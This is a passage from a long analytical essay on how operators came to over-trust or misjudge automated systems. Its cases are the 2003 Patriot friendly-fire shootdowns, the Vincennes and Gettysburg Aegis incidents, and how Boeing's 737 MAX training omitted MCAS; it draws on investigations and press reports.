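After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before any launch, so they had batteries put their launchers on standby. The computers could then stay in automatic mode without being able to fire. This improvised safeguard worked only while everyone remembered that returning the launchers to ready would let the computers fire automatically.

On 2 April, Patriot displayed a false ballistic missile track, which Hawley attributes to electromagnetic interference. Two batteries reported an incoming missile to their command centre, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. The tactical director there ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." By Hawley's account, the director only wanted the batteries to prepare. But they were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready.

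The battery fired two PAC-3s, a new type of interceptor that uses its own seeker near the end of its flight and destroys a target by hitting it. There was no ballistic missile, and the interceptors homed in on an F/A-18 returning to the aircraft carrier *Kitty Hawk*. Its pilot, Nathan White, died. Hawley has never believed that the launch crew knew for certain what it had fired at.

Operators can abort a Patriot missile in flight. The Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director because he had not ended the engagement. Hawley thought the recommendation was unfair and an example of hindsight bias. A Central Command spokeswoman later said that no disciplinary action was warranted (Ricks, 2004, *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*).

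Over-trust explains this shootdown less well than the first. The commanders had become wary of automatic fire, so the launchers were on standby. The tactical director either did not know or did not remember what his order would trigger. Units had adopted the standby arrangement only within the previous ten days or so, too late for any pre-war course to cover it. A course that explained how the firing logic worked, instead of teaching sequences of actions, might still have helped someone foresee the result.

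Trust mattered earlier, when the batteries and the command centre accepted the false missile as real. A matching report from a second battery may have looked like confirmation. In MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005), Theodore Postol, an MIT professor and long-standing critic of Patriot, suggested that batteries close together had picked up each other's radar signals. If he is right, the second report added much less evidence than it seemed to.

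In a third incident, between the two shootdowns, a crew left its Patriot system running automatically and unsupervised while they took cover, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems*. The radar misidentified an American F-16 as hostile, and the system targeted it. The F-16 fired on the battery, and no one was hurt.

### How often was Patriot right?

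Hawley gives Patriot's rate of friendly fire as 18%, or two of 11 engagements. A crew deciding how far to trust its screen would need that figure broken down by type of target. US crews engaged ten supposed ballistic missiles, of which nine were real. The one supposed anti-radiation missile they engaged was the Tornado. A single case cannot establish an error rate, but no crew in this war had a successful engagement to justify trusting that classification. Even the nine-in-ten figure for ballistic missiles may overstate the system's accuracy, because it leaves out any false tracks that crews saw and did not fire on.

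The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, compared the nine enemy missiles with about 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft, more than 4,000 friendly flights for each missile. It estimated that the some 60 Patriot batteries in the region could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very rare error could kill someone. As with the radar alarm in a crowded sky, when friendly aircraft far outnumber missiles, a system that classifies almost every aircraft correctly can still be unreliable when it signals an attack.

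The panel found that crews had been trained to trust the software and had worked under a largely automatic protocol, an approach that would have suited heavy missile attacks. It suited the conditions in Iraq poorly. The Army's training might have produced roughly the right level of trust for a war with many more missiles and fewer friendly aircraft. Distrusting the system in general would also have been a mistake, since the panel counted eight of the nine missile engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success.

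### Twelve years of learning to trust it

The Army's confidence in Patriot grew out of the 1991 Gulf War. President George H. W. Bush told Raytheon, Patriot's maker, that the system had shot down 41 of 42 Scuds. According to MIT Technology Review, a congressional panel concluded in 1992 that Patriot had downed no more than four of 47, and that Raytheon and the Bush administration had misled the public and Congress. Experts kept arguing about the true number for years. *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999) reviews the dispute.

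Hawley says the Army came out of the war "very full of itself" about Patriot, grew complacent and began to rely on the automatic mode more than it should have. There had been anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but no crew had shot one down. In 1992 he urged caution to the people who developed the system and its training, without success. The Army then reduced its crews' experience and the amount of training they received.

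The training also narrowed. A briefing by the Army Center for Lessons Learned, which Government Executive obtained in 2003, reported that the officers controlling Patriot fire had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had "atrophied". Crews had thus practised least with aircraft such as the Tornado and the F/A-18.

*Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006) estimated how long it took to qualify for a Patriot control post and compared that with the time needed for two similar jobs.

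| Operator | Time to qualify |
|---|---|
| US Army Patriot officer | About 8 months |
| US Army Patriot enlisted operator | About 9 months |
| Israeli Patriot officer | At least 31 months |
| US air traffic controller (en route) | 28 to 40 months |

Enlisted soldiers spent 19 weeks of those nine months at an Army school, more than half of it on maintenance, which left under ten weeks to learn how to fight an air battle. They then had as little as four months of on-the-job training. Israeli crews also took regular practical exams after qualifying, and anyone who failed came off alert duty automatically.

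This comparison shows that another army found longer training practical, but not that it prevented errors, because Hawley and colleagues did not compare how often the two countries' crews misidentified aircraft. The American figures are also estimates from conversations with experts, and the Israeli total includes time serving in a unit between courses.

The Army board's main complaint was that crews practised "rote drills" when they needed "high-level judgment". Drills make sense for setting up a launcher, because the correct steps hardly change, but in an air battle the correct action depends on whether the computer has correctly identified the object on the screen. The board considered Patriot "too lethal" for crews "trained to such a limited standard".

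Hawley and Mares (2007), in *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams*, identify that standard as Table VIII, the entry-level certificate for a Patriot crew. People they interviewed called it a "learners permit". A crew with this certificate could handle situations where things were what they appeared to be. A crew could presumably pass by always agreeing with the computer, since an exercise without false tracks gives no reason to disagree. Hawley and Mares also warn that crews start to recognise a training scenario after about three uses and then play to win it. More practice with the same scenarios could therefore raise scores and confidence without making crews better at spotting mistakes.

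A series of Army operational tests had shown that Patriot's software sometimes misclassified aircraft. Hawley found that the upgrades had not fully fixed the problem and that nobody had added the information to operator training. Crews continued to believe that Patriot would not confuse an aircraft with a missile.

### Taking away the authority to fire

After the second shootdown, the Air Force, which had operational control of Patriot units, barred them from firing, even in self-defence, unless an Air Force controller specifically approved it. A ballistic missile often leaves too little time for that. In Hawley's view, the decision effectively took Patriot out of the war. No Patriot battery fired again in that campaign, and by luck no more ballistic missiles came. Hawley reported in 2017 that similar restrictions were still in place.

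Commanders imposed this change in reliance, whatever the crews believed. It did no visible harm because Iraq stopped firing missiles. If Iraq had fired another, the restriction might have let through the kind of weapon that Patriot had been intercepting. The restriction was also much broader than the evidence justified. The two errors were reasons to be more doubtful about supposed anti-radiation missiles and to check ballistic missile tracks better, but the new rule covered every target.

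Later changes were more selective. Keeping launchers on standby had become routine in some units, and the Army replaced that practice with a control called Weapon Safe, which Hawley describes in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011). When Weapon Safe is on, an operator has to agree to each engagement. Instructors also added incidents like those of 2003 to the training and taught students to query the system about its classifications. Hawley and Mares wanted operators to avoid both "blind faith in the system and wholesale mistrust".

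### The courses of 2005 and 2006

The Army also produced new software, Post-Deployment Build 6, to correct many of the faults the war had exposed. Before testing it with soldiers, the Army gave one unit new equipment training, and the unit then trained together as crews. Observers from the Army Research Laboratory followed the preparation from autumn 2005 to summer 2006.

The unit completed its training events, but individuals and crews did not meet their performance objectives. Hawley writes that this happened because the trainers concentrated on getting through events and paid too little attention to the air battle, the main subject of the test. He also cites low standards, unsuitable methods and poor feedback on crews' mistakes. Without good feedback, a crew can repeat an exercise and not learn whether it was right to trust the machine.

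During the test, crews again shot down friendly aircraft, this time in simulation, and Hawley wrote that the conditions that lead to such errors occurred "all-too-frequent[ly]". He gives no count, so readers cannot tell from his report whether the new software and training had made crews better than those of 2003. The poor preparation also made the test harder to interpret, because a mistake could have come from the software, the crew or both. Test staff rewrote some events to avoid tasks the crews could not do, which would have hidden part of the problem.

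The Army's evaluators concluded that operators needed more training for the new software than the Army's standard provided. Even so, the request for conditional release mostly left out the training problems, and Hawley's team felt "enormous pressure" to support it. The difficulty was partly administrative, because the evaluator could inform the commands that run the schools and the units of a training fault but could not require them to act. When a test reveals a hardware fault, the programme manager has to produce a plan to fix it, and the evaluator checks on progress.

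The problem persisted. In the 2011 article, Hawley quotes the Pentagon's test director, Michael Gilmore, who said of a later Patriot test that the system required a level of expertise that "exceeds the current Army training standard".

### Who taught the crews, and what Raytheon did

The American crews of 2003 learned to operate Patriot in Army courses and then in their units. The Army decided how long the training lasted, certified the crews and put inexperienced people in key posts. According to Hawley, the Army instructed crews to trust the system without question. Its courses left out the misclassifications it had found in its own tests. A buyer can therefore miscalibrate its crews' trust in a system without any vendor instructors.

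It is less clear who was responsible for the 2005 and 2006 training. Hawley and Mares report that the test unit ran the crew training itself, but neither they nor Hawley's separate report says who wrote or taught the new equipment course that came before it. Raytheon may or may not have been involved in that course. The course's failures are good evidence that completing a course does not make a crew competent, but they can't be used as evidence about vendors.

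Raytheon did influence the crews' work in other ways. DOT&E, the Pentagon's test office, lists it as Patriot's prime contractor. Hawley traces the crews' failings partly to earlier decisions by software engineers and procedure writers from both the government and the vendor. He says the prime contractor and the Army's developers and testers were among those who overlooked or played down the problems of control and training, and he faults his own field, human factors, for missing them too. The exaggerated claims of 1991 may have raised crews' trust before their training began, although nobody measured whether they did.

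After the shootdowns, Raytheon spokesman Guy Shields defended Patriot, telling SpaceNews that the Defense Science Board had validated that the system performed as designed. He told MIT Technology Review that two of the main shortfalls, identifying aircraft and knowing what else was in the sky, went beyond Patriot. The board had said that, but it had also criticised Patriot's own software, displays and operating philosophy. A system can perform as designed and still classify a Tornado as a missile if its criteria are too broad.

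Raytheon does teach Patriot to some foreign buyers. Edwards (2017), in *Army Taps Raytheon for Patriot Missile Defense Training*, reported a contract worth up to $163.3 million to train Qatar's air force. Defense Daily's *Contract Award Raytheon Southeast Asia Systems Co* describes a later $145 million contract, which drew one bid, for new equipment training, maintenance depot work and technical assistance. Comparing Qatari and American crews might reveal something about vendor teaching, but only if both faced the same false tracks and the researchers allowed for differences in experience.

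Replacing vendor instructors with independent ones would have made little difference for the American crews, because the Army was already in charge. They lacked a way for bad test results to reach their lessons. The pressure to release the new software also came from within a military programme. Officials who have bought a system and promised that it works can be as reluctant as its maker to dwell on its faults.

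### Can training make people reliable monitors?

Vane described the crew's job as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic. After 35 years with Patriot, Hawley doubted that training could prepare people for it. He wrote that humans are very poor at this kind of supervision and that expecting them to do it reliably is in many respects unreasonable. He no longer knew what "adequately trained" meant for the job. In 2006, he and his colleagues had already questioned whether even well-prepared operators could tell when to trust the automation.

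His doubt covers two different abilities, staying alert through long quiet periods and judging a warning when it comes. Research supports him on the first, and more lessons are unlikely to make anyone attentive for 24 hours. But in both shootdowns people saw a track, believed the computer's label and acted on it, so neither happened because a crew missed a warning. Better judgement might have saved the Tornado, at least if the Patriot crew had a minute to decide.

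In the spacecraft experiments, students improved mainly at handling the kind of failure they had practised. The Patriot crews mistakenly accepted a false label, so the most relevant practice for them would be with friendly aircraft that the computer mislabels as missiles.

Hawley still recommended training, in the form of long, hands-on practice with difficult cases and expert feedback. He and Mares cite a rule of thumb that entry-level expertise in a complex job takes about 5,000 hours. His team and the Army's air defence school tried this kind of practice with an operational unit. He reports positive results, and says that units could later obtain the training equipment but that there was little follow-up on the teaching method. The strongest version of his remedy therefore remains largely untested on Patriot.

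Adding the events of 2003 to a course is not enough by itself. Crews who learn that a descending jet may appear as an anti-radiation missile may watch for that one error and still trust the computer about everything else. Hawley reported in 2017 that errors like those of 2003 still occurred in Patriot tests, especially when events departed from the script.

Changing the machine can make the operator's job more manageable. With Weapon Safe on, no missile launches if a tired or confused crew does nothing, so friendly aircraft no longer depend on someone intervening in time. But a crew that has to approve every shot might not keep up with a large missile attack, which is why Hawley still saw a need for highly automated fire. Crews therefore also need to practise deciding when to let the computer shoot.

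## Knowing the system's present condition: Aegis warships in 1988 and 2024

The Patriot crews of 2003 had never learned about errors that the Army had already seen in its own tests. The crews of two US Navy cruisers that shot down the wrong aircraft had a more immediate problem. They were wrong about what their equipment was detecting that day. Both ships used Aegis, a combat system that links a powerful radar to computers, displays and weapons and can track many aircraft and missiles at once. On USS *Vincennes* in 1988, Aegis had correct data, but it never reached the captain. On USS *Gettysburg* in 2024, important equipment had failed, but the people on duty thought it was working.

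### What Aegis recorded about Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Iran Air Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that military and civilian aircraft shared. Seven minutes later the ship destroyed the airliner with two missiles, killing all 290 people aboard. Rear Admiral William Fogarty's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) compared the ship's data tapes with what the crew remembered.

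| | What Aegis recorded | What the crew reported |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Climbing steadily, to 13,500 feet when the missile hit | Descending shortly before the captain fired |
| Speed | About 385 knots at launch | 445 knots, in the ship's written report that day |
| IFF reply | Mode III only, which any aircraft can send | Mode II, a military reply, with a code linked to Iranian F-14s |
| Type of aircraft | None | F-14 fighter |

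The Aegis radar could not show operators how large an aircraft was, and the system did not identify the Airbus as an airliner. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement of the report that Aegis was "never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft". An operator first labelled the Airbus "unknown, assumed enemy", and about three minutes later another tagged it as an F-14 on the large screen. The recorded data fitted an airliner but did not prove that it was one, since Iranian military aircraft also sent Mode III replies and sometimes followed civilian routes.

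Fogarty concluded that the captain, Will Rogers, might not have fired if he had relied only on the computer's information. Fogarty's superiors disagreed about how much the false altitude mattered. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the last report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal. Crowe doubted that it was decisive, because the aircraft was still approaching, had not answered warnings and was low enough to attack.

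### How the crew came to believe in an F-14

The F-14 report probably began with a real signal from a different aircraft. The identification operator selected the airliner on his console as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The selection symbol moved with the airliner, but the area from which a separate display collected IFF replies stayed over the airfield unless he moved it by hand. Atmospheric conditions carried signals unusually far that day, so the reply could have come from a military aircraft on the ground. The main Aegis computer, which matched each reply to a track, never assigned a Mode II reply to the airliner.

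A course can teach operators that the IFF collection area does not follow the aircraft they have selected, and Fogarty asked the Navy to review how it trained Aegis operators to use IFF. He also asked engineers to look for a way to make the area follow the aircraft. That change would be more dependable than training because operators would have one less thing to remember during a battle.

The reports of a descent are harder to explain. They came mainly from the tactical information coordinator, an enlisted sailor whose display would have shown the aircraft climbing. Two Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress unconsciously distort new information to fit what they expect. The crew had good reason to expect an attack. Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, intelligence had warned of trouble over the 4 July weekend, and an Iraqi aircraft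 had hit another American ship, USS *Stark*, the year before. Fogarty also considered simpler mistakes possible, such as the coordinator reading out distances that others took for altitudes.

Some of the crew's memories probably formed after the missiles hit. One supervisor remembered the aircraft being at 7,800 feet before the launch, but according to the tapes it reached that height 33 seconds after impact, as it fell. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* recounts that Crowe first told the public the plane was diving and outside its normal air corridor. Fogarty found both statements wrong.

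The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* gives another explanation for the reported descent. Aegis first gave the airliner the track number 4474, then switched to 4131, the number the nearby frigate USS *Sides* was using for it. The computer reassigned 4474 to a US Navy jet. When Rogers asked about 4474, he was told it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the jet.

Fogarty's timeline partly supports this account. About two minutes before the launch, one operator briefly selected track number 4474, which by then was assigned to an aircraft 110 nautical miles away, flying at 448 knots. Fogarty ruled out the possibility that two aircraft had the number 4131 at the same time. If the Navy historians are right, Rogers asked a sensible question, but the answer he got, though accurate, described another aircraft, and stress played a smaller part than the first investigation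 suggested.

Mistakes were harder to catch because the large screens in front of the captain could not show live altitude, so someone had to read it from a small display. The officer advising Rogers on air defence had one at his console but did not check it. He said of the sailors' reports, "I had no reason to doubt them." The senior officers relied on colleagues to tell them what the machine showed, unlike participants in the experiments on algorithm aversion, who saw correct advice and rejected it. More trust in Aegis would not have helped unless it led someone to look at the altitude before firing.

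Trust in Aegis did harm on the frigate *Sides*. Its captain had judged the aircraft to be a civilian airliner, but he did not pass on his assessment because he assumed that the cruiser's Aegis radar gave *Vincennes* a better picture than his own.

Recent experience also gave the crews the misleading impression that an aircraft they challenged was very unlikely to be an airliner. In the month before the shootdown, US ships in the region issued 150 radio challenges, 125 to Iranian military aircraft and two to airliners, although at least 1,775 commercial flights passed through one nearby control centre in a single week that July. Ships rarely challenged airliners because most flew high and were easy to identify. An airliner climbing out of a shared military airfield, 27 minutes late, was much harder to recognise.

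Fogarty considered the crew adequately trained, although the ship had left for the Gulf at five days' notice and missed two exercises designed for the region. The crew had practised against missiles, fast boats and attacking aircraft, and during one exercise in the Philippines had to pick out the attackers from other air traffic. Fogarty wanted more of this practice and suggested that some target drones in live missile exercises should fly like airliners, close to simulated enemies.

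### Training teams to make decisions under stress

The shootdown and the attack on *Stark* led to a research programme, Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). McCarthy, Johnston and Paris describe its goal in *Toward Development of a Tactical Decision Making Under Stress Integrated Trainer* as developing and applying principles of human performance and training. The Naval Ocean Systems Center in San Diego ran the programme with the Navy's training systems centre in Orlando, so the Navy did not leave this research to the companies that built Aegis.

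Researchers built a laboratory with six linked workstations that, according to Kowalski, simulated an Aegis cruiser's combat information centre, the room where the crew tracks and fights targets. The equipment recorded what each team member did during difficult scenarios, so the researchers could study how a team made a decision as well as whether it was right.

The programme tried several kinds of training. The chapter titles of its main book, which the bookseller Schweitzer Online lists, include these:

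- stress exposure training, which prepares people to work under pressure
- cross training, in which members learn something of one another's jobs
- training in adaptation and coordination, for teams whose workload changes
- training for team leaders, to help their teams learn
- critical thinking for tactical decisions.

These methods address what went wrong on *Vincennes*. An officer who had learned the coordinator's job would have known which display to check, and a team that had practiced questioning its first conclusion might have noticed that only one source had reported a military signal.

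It is less clear how much the training helped. Smith, a Navy researcher, wrote that the first seven years of TADMUS were highly successful in showing separate effects of training and of decision aids on combat teams, but did not give the size of either effect. A thesis, *The Effectiveness of Tactical Adaptation and Coordination Training on Team Performance*, found no conclusive evidence that the level of stress in its experiment affected how well teams performed. No laboratory could safely reproduce the fear of being sunk, and if the stress in an experiment is too mild to make teams worse, the experiment can't show that training protects them from it.

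Better teamwork would also not have been enough for a crew that did not know its equipment was failing, because someone still had to notice the fault and tell the others.

### The night of 22 December 2024

*Gettysburg* was defending the aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman* and its escorts in the Red Sea against the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen. The cruiser carried the latest version of Aegis, according to the American Homefront Project (2025). The Navy released a heavily redacted investigation in December 2025. According to press accounts of it, several protections failed on the same night.

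The carrier launched strikes on Yemen on the evening of 21 December. *Gettysburg* was in charge of the group's air defence but had not helped plan the strikes, and its crew did not properly understand when the aircraft would leave and return. Link 16, a network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, stopped working for about three hours that evening. The Houthis responded sooner than expected, and commanders reassigned some strike aircraft to defend the group, which surprised the cruiser's captain, Justin Hodges.

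The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that the watch in the combat information centre was changing over as the jets came back. The crew had reduced the cruiser's radar coverage because a helicopter was landing on board. The radar on an early-warning aircraft overhead had a fault, and the cruiser's IFF system was malfunctioning. Some people on *Gettysburg* believed all the friendly aircraft had already landed.

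Two F/A-18s appeared on *Gettysburg*'s screens as "unknown", and the ship's crew took them for anti-ship cruise missiles and fired a missile at each. The two people in the first jet ejected just before it was hit, and both survived. The second missile passed about 100 feet from the other jet. The ship's crew had also targeted a third F/A-18 but did not fire on it. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The officer in charge of the strike group's watch did not order the ship to cease fire for almost five minutes.

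In The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, Howard Altman quotes investigators' findings that Link 16 had been "noticeably degraded" for weeks before the shootdown and that several operators knew of frequent IFF problems. The display sometimes showed old replies, left out replies in Mode 5 (which DOT&E describes as a secure, encrypted form of IFF), or failed to match replies with shared radar tracks. The people on watch during the shootdown did not know that the IFF system was down, and the crew had not properly reported the failures up the chain of command.

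The cruiser also had little chance to find such problems alongside the rest of the group, since it had operated with them on only seven of the previous 45 days. A shortage of refuelling ships had cut a planned ten-day group exercise to two days. One strike group official told investigators that they had to keep moving down a list of events and never had time to find out that something did not work and try another way.

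### What it means when an aircraft does not reply

A missing IFF reply is evidence of an enemy only if the IFF system works. Suppose that one in ten contacts approaching a ship is a missile and the rest are friendly aircraft. Missiles never reply, and a working IFF system gets a reply from 99% of friendly aircraft. (These numbers are invented for illustration.) The chance that a contact without a reply is a missile then depends on the equipment:

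| Condition of the IFF system | Chance that a silent contact is a missile |
|---|---|
| Working | 92% |
| Failing one time in five | 35% |
| Not working at all | 10% |

The operator sees the same thing in all three cases. When IFF is not working at all, a missing reply adds no information, and the chance stays at one in ten. Occasional failure may be the most dangerous condition, because a crew that saw the system work an hour ago has reason to trust it now.

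A crew cannot learn from a course ashore which row of the table applies on a given night. A graduate whose trust is perfectly calibrated when the course ends could be badly wrong a week later, after a component fails or an update introduces a fault. Even regular maintenance may not find a fault soon enough. *Vincennes* had its last half-yearly IFF antenna check before the shootdown in February 1988. The next was due on 12 July, nine days after the shootdown, and it found that one of the antenna's 16 phase shifters, which steer its beam, had no output. Fogarty did not think any equipment fault contributed to the shootdown, but nobody aboard could have known on 3 July whether that part was working.

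A course can still prepare people to find out the system's condition. Trainees can practise with missing and outdated IFF replies, learn what else could produce the same display, and learn not to take over a watch until they have heard which equipment is faulty. They can also test IFF on an aircraft whose identity they know, such as the ship's own helicopter. That test might miss an intermittent fault, so the crew would still need a record of earlier failures.

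### Who was to blame

Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* reports that investigators faulted people throughout the chain of command for missing warning signs, not speaking up, and relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology. Air Force Times quotes a more specific finding of "expectation and false belief" that Link 16 and IFF were working.

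This is over-trust, but it differs from believing that a system never fails. A person who knew that IFF was imperfect could have made the same mistake by assuming that it was working that night. The case also complicates the comparison by Kahn and colleagues, who credited the Navy's Aegis practices with favouring human judgement over the machine. Those practices may have helped in general, but they did not stop this crew from believing a faulty picture.

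Investigators put most of the blame on Hodges. They called his decision "neither reasonable nor prudent", according to Breaking Defense, or "neither responsible nor prudent", according to The War Zone. They accepted that some earlier decisions had been outside his control, but thought he could have understood and reduced the problems with his equipment and his crew's proficiency. The Navy relieved him of command in January 2025. The investigators also wrote that action at several levels could have prevented the shootdown. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, admitted that he had misjudged the combined risk from the group's equipment and proficiency.

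Fogarty had been much kinder to Rogers, whose decision he called prudent. Fogarty asked whether the decision made sense given what Rogers's team had told him, whereas the later investigators judged Hodges against all the information available to him. By that standard, Rogers might have fared worse, since the correct altitude was on a display near his seat.

Blaming the captain can also draw attention away from the equipment. In 1988, Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported that leaks from the Fogarty investigation faulted the operators, not Aegis. Crowe said that Aegis had performed as designed, but recommended redesigning its displays so that a captain could pick out the vital information. The Aviationist writes that no mechanical failures contributed to the 2024 shootdown, which is hard to reconcile with the IFF malfunction described in the same article. The investigators quoted by The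 War Zone counted the condition of IFF and Link 16 among the circumstances of the shootdown.

Navy officials told reporters the Navy had spent more than $55 million since the shootdown correcting deficiencies in Aegis. One said that the IFF problem affected ships "across the board", not just cruisers, and that the Navy was working with industry to fix the software. The Navy also started 15 training initiatives, led by its Naval Surface and Mine Warfighting Development Center. Neither figure shows whether a watch officer is now more likely to hear about a fault before taking over. A crew could test that directly by disabling IFF during an exercise and timing how long it takes everyone who needs to know to find out.

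### Who knew about the faults

The Navy and the manufacturer each knew about some of Aegis's faults, and a crew has to learn about the two kinds of fault on *Gettysburg* in different ways. A software defect may affect every ship with the same version, so engineers can find it by comparing data from many ships. If something fails on one ship one evening, its crew may be the only people who know.

The Navy already had a fast system for sharing lessons that applied to many ships. *US Navy making Aegis updates, training changes based on Houthi attacks* (Eckstein, 2024) described it nine months before the shootdown. After each engagement in the Red Sea, ships sent their recorded data and an account of events to the Warfighting Development Center. The centre's experts studied this material with Navy engineers, the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory and Lockheed Martin, which develops Aegis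 software updates with the Navy. The centre then sent advice to the ships, briefed those about to deploy, and added recent attacks to their advanced training.

In this arrangement the Navy led the analysis and Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer, took part, so the Navy did not have to wait for the company to write a new course. The Aegis Training Center did a simpler version of this in 1988, when it briefed *Vincennes* less than two months before the shootdown on lessons about using the ship's radar in the Gulf.

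In the system Eckstein describes, lessons came mainly from engagements with Houthi weapons, so an IFF fault could go unnoticed if it had not yet caused a ship to fire at anything. In the remarks The War Zone quotes, the official who called the IFF problem widespread said that "we discovered" this, but did not say when, or whether Lockheed Martin had known earlier. It is therefore impossible to tell whether the manufacturer withheld anything, and there is no evidence that it did.

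Faster software updates fix defects sooner, but they also make training go out of date sooner. Lockheed Martin and the Navy could send small changes to ships already in the Middle East without waiting for the next major version. A crew that had trained on the old software needed to know what the update had fixed, what it had left unchanged, and whether it had created new problems.

Several operators on *Gettysburg* had seen the IFF system fail, but the people who replaced them weren't told. That information had to come from the operators themselves, because neither Lockheed Martin nor a school ashore could have passed it on in time.

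## What the course leaves out: the Boeing 737 MAX

In a 2021 agreement with US prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its employees had deceived the regulator about a piece of flight-control software on the 737 MAX airliner, and that pilots' manuals and training materials left the software out as a result. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people aboard. There is no evidence that the maker of *Gettysburg*'s combat system withheld anything about the system's faults.

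The MAX case bears on military training even though the aircraft is a civil airliner and its software was neither a weapon nor a decision aid. Like operators of automated weapons, the pilots had to notice when the automation went wrong and stop it. The company that sold the automation also strongly influenced what they learned about it, and investigators later obtained its internal emails, which seldom happens with a weapon. The case is less informative about trust, because pilots who had never heard of the software had no view of how reliable it was. They trusted the aircraft to behave like the older 737s they already flew.

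### How the software worked

The MAX had larger engines than its predecessor, the 737 Next Generation (NG), which changed how the aircraft handled. In one sharp, high-speed turn that airliners make only in certification tests, the nose tended to rise. To counter this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. According to the Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement*, MCAS at first worked only in that turn, at about Mach 0.6 to 0.8. Boeing later extended the range down to about Mach 0.2, so MCAS could also act at take-off and landing speeds.

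MCAS relied on a sensor that measures the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. A high reading can mean the wing is about to lose lift. The MAX had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time, so a single false reading could set it off. On the first MAX to crash, a Lion Air aircraft, mechanics had just fitted a replacement sensor that was wrong by 21 degrees, and the installation test did not reveal the error.

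Once triggered, MCAS could move the stabiliser for up to ten seconds. The pilots could stop and reverse the movement with switches on the control column, but MCAS could start it again five seconds after they released the switches. To end the cycle, they had to recognise that the stabiliser was moving by itself and use two cutout switches to disconnect its motor. This was part of an existing checklist for a "runaway stabiliser". The same false reading also made the control column shake and set off alerts about airspeed and altitude.

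Another alert, which tells pilots that the two angle-of-attack sensors disagree, would have pointed to the cause. It was supposed to be standard on every MAX. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) reports that a software error limited it to aircraft whose buyers had paid for an optional gauge, less than 20% of the fleet. Boeing knew this from August 2017 and planned to fix it in 2020, but told neither the airlines nor the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) until after the first crash. Pilots who knew about the alert could have taken its absence as a sign that the sensors agreed.

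### A training target set in 2011

When pilots move to a new version of an aircraft they already fly, the FAA decides how much extra training they need, on a scale from Level A to Level E. Level A means reading, Level B generally includes a computer course, and Level D generally includes training in a full-flight simulator.

Boeing launched the MAX in 2011 to compete with Airbus's A320neo, and wanted NG pilots to need no more than Level B training. That December it agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million for every MAX delivered if, for any reason, Southwest's pilots could not fly the two versions interchangeably. It also agreed to cover training costs beyond ten hours if the FAA required a simulator or a longer course.

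The committee estimates that a simulator requirement would have cost Boeing nearly $400 million under this contract. The terms it describes don't fully support that estimate, because one simulator session would not necessarily have stopped pilots from flying both versions, and the total appears to include 115 aircraft that Southwest had only an option to buy. Boeing still stood to lose a lot of money if the FAA found the versions too different.

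Boeing also had reasonable arguments for keeping the MAX similar to the NG. Keith Leverkuhn, who ran the MAX programme, told the committee that a pilot might fly an NG and then a MAX on the same day, and should not have to keep remembering which was which. Simulators were scarce. In January 2020 American Airlines had one MAX simulator for its 4,200 737 pilots. Training them all, two at a time in three-hour sessions, day and night, would have taken almost nine months.

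But the target began to influence what Boeing told people about the aircraft. In May 2013, the chief engineer's list of threats to the target included an autopilot change that MCAS required. A month later, an email summarising a meeting warned that presenting MCAS as a new function could mean "greater certification and training impact".

The Level B training target also influenced the lessons. In 2014 Mark Forkner, who led Boeing's technical pilots for the MAX, was working with a colleague on checklists for the training manual. He recommended "the path with the least risk to Level B", which meant presenting one technique as an intuitive, basic skill that the checklist could assume pilots had. His colleague feared that it was no longer intuitive for younger pilots and those who relied heavily on automation. Forkner replied that this was probably true, but that the training target left them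 little choice.

Boeing announced in July 2014 that NG pilots would not need a simulator course, but the FAA did not decide this, even provisionally, until August 2016. In May 2015 the FAA's Aircraft Evaluation Group, which sets the training level, listed six systems that might need more training than Boeing proposed. It eventually accepted Boeing's answers on all of them. MCAS was not on the list, because Boeing had described it as an addition to an existing system.

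### How MCAS disappeared from the manual

In March 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds. The same month, Forkner asked the FAA to let the company remove MCAS from the crew manual. The FAA's training staff agreed, believing that the system still activated only in a manoeuvre that airline pilots would not normally fly. Leaving it out would have been defensible if they had been right, since no manual can describe every piece of software.

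Forkner seems to have believed it too. On 15 November 2016 he noticed MCAS operating at low speed while he was flying a simulator. He wrote to a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)", and the colleague replied that nobody had told the two of them.

| Group | When it learned what MCAS could do |
|---|---|
| Boeing engineers working on MCAS | By March 2016 |
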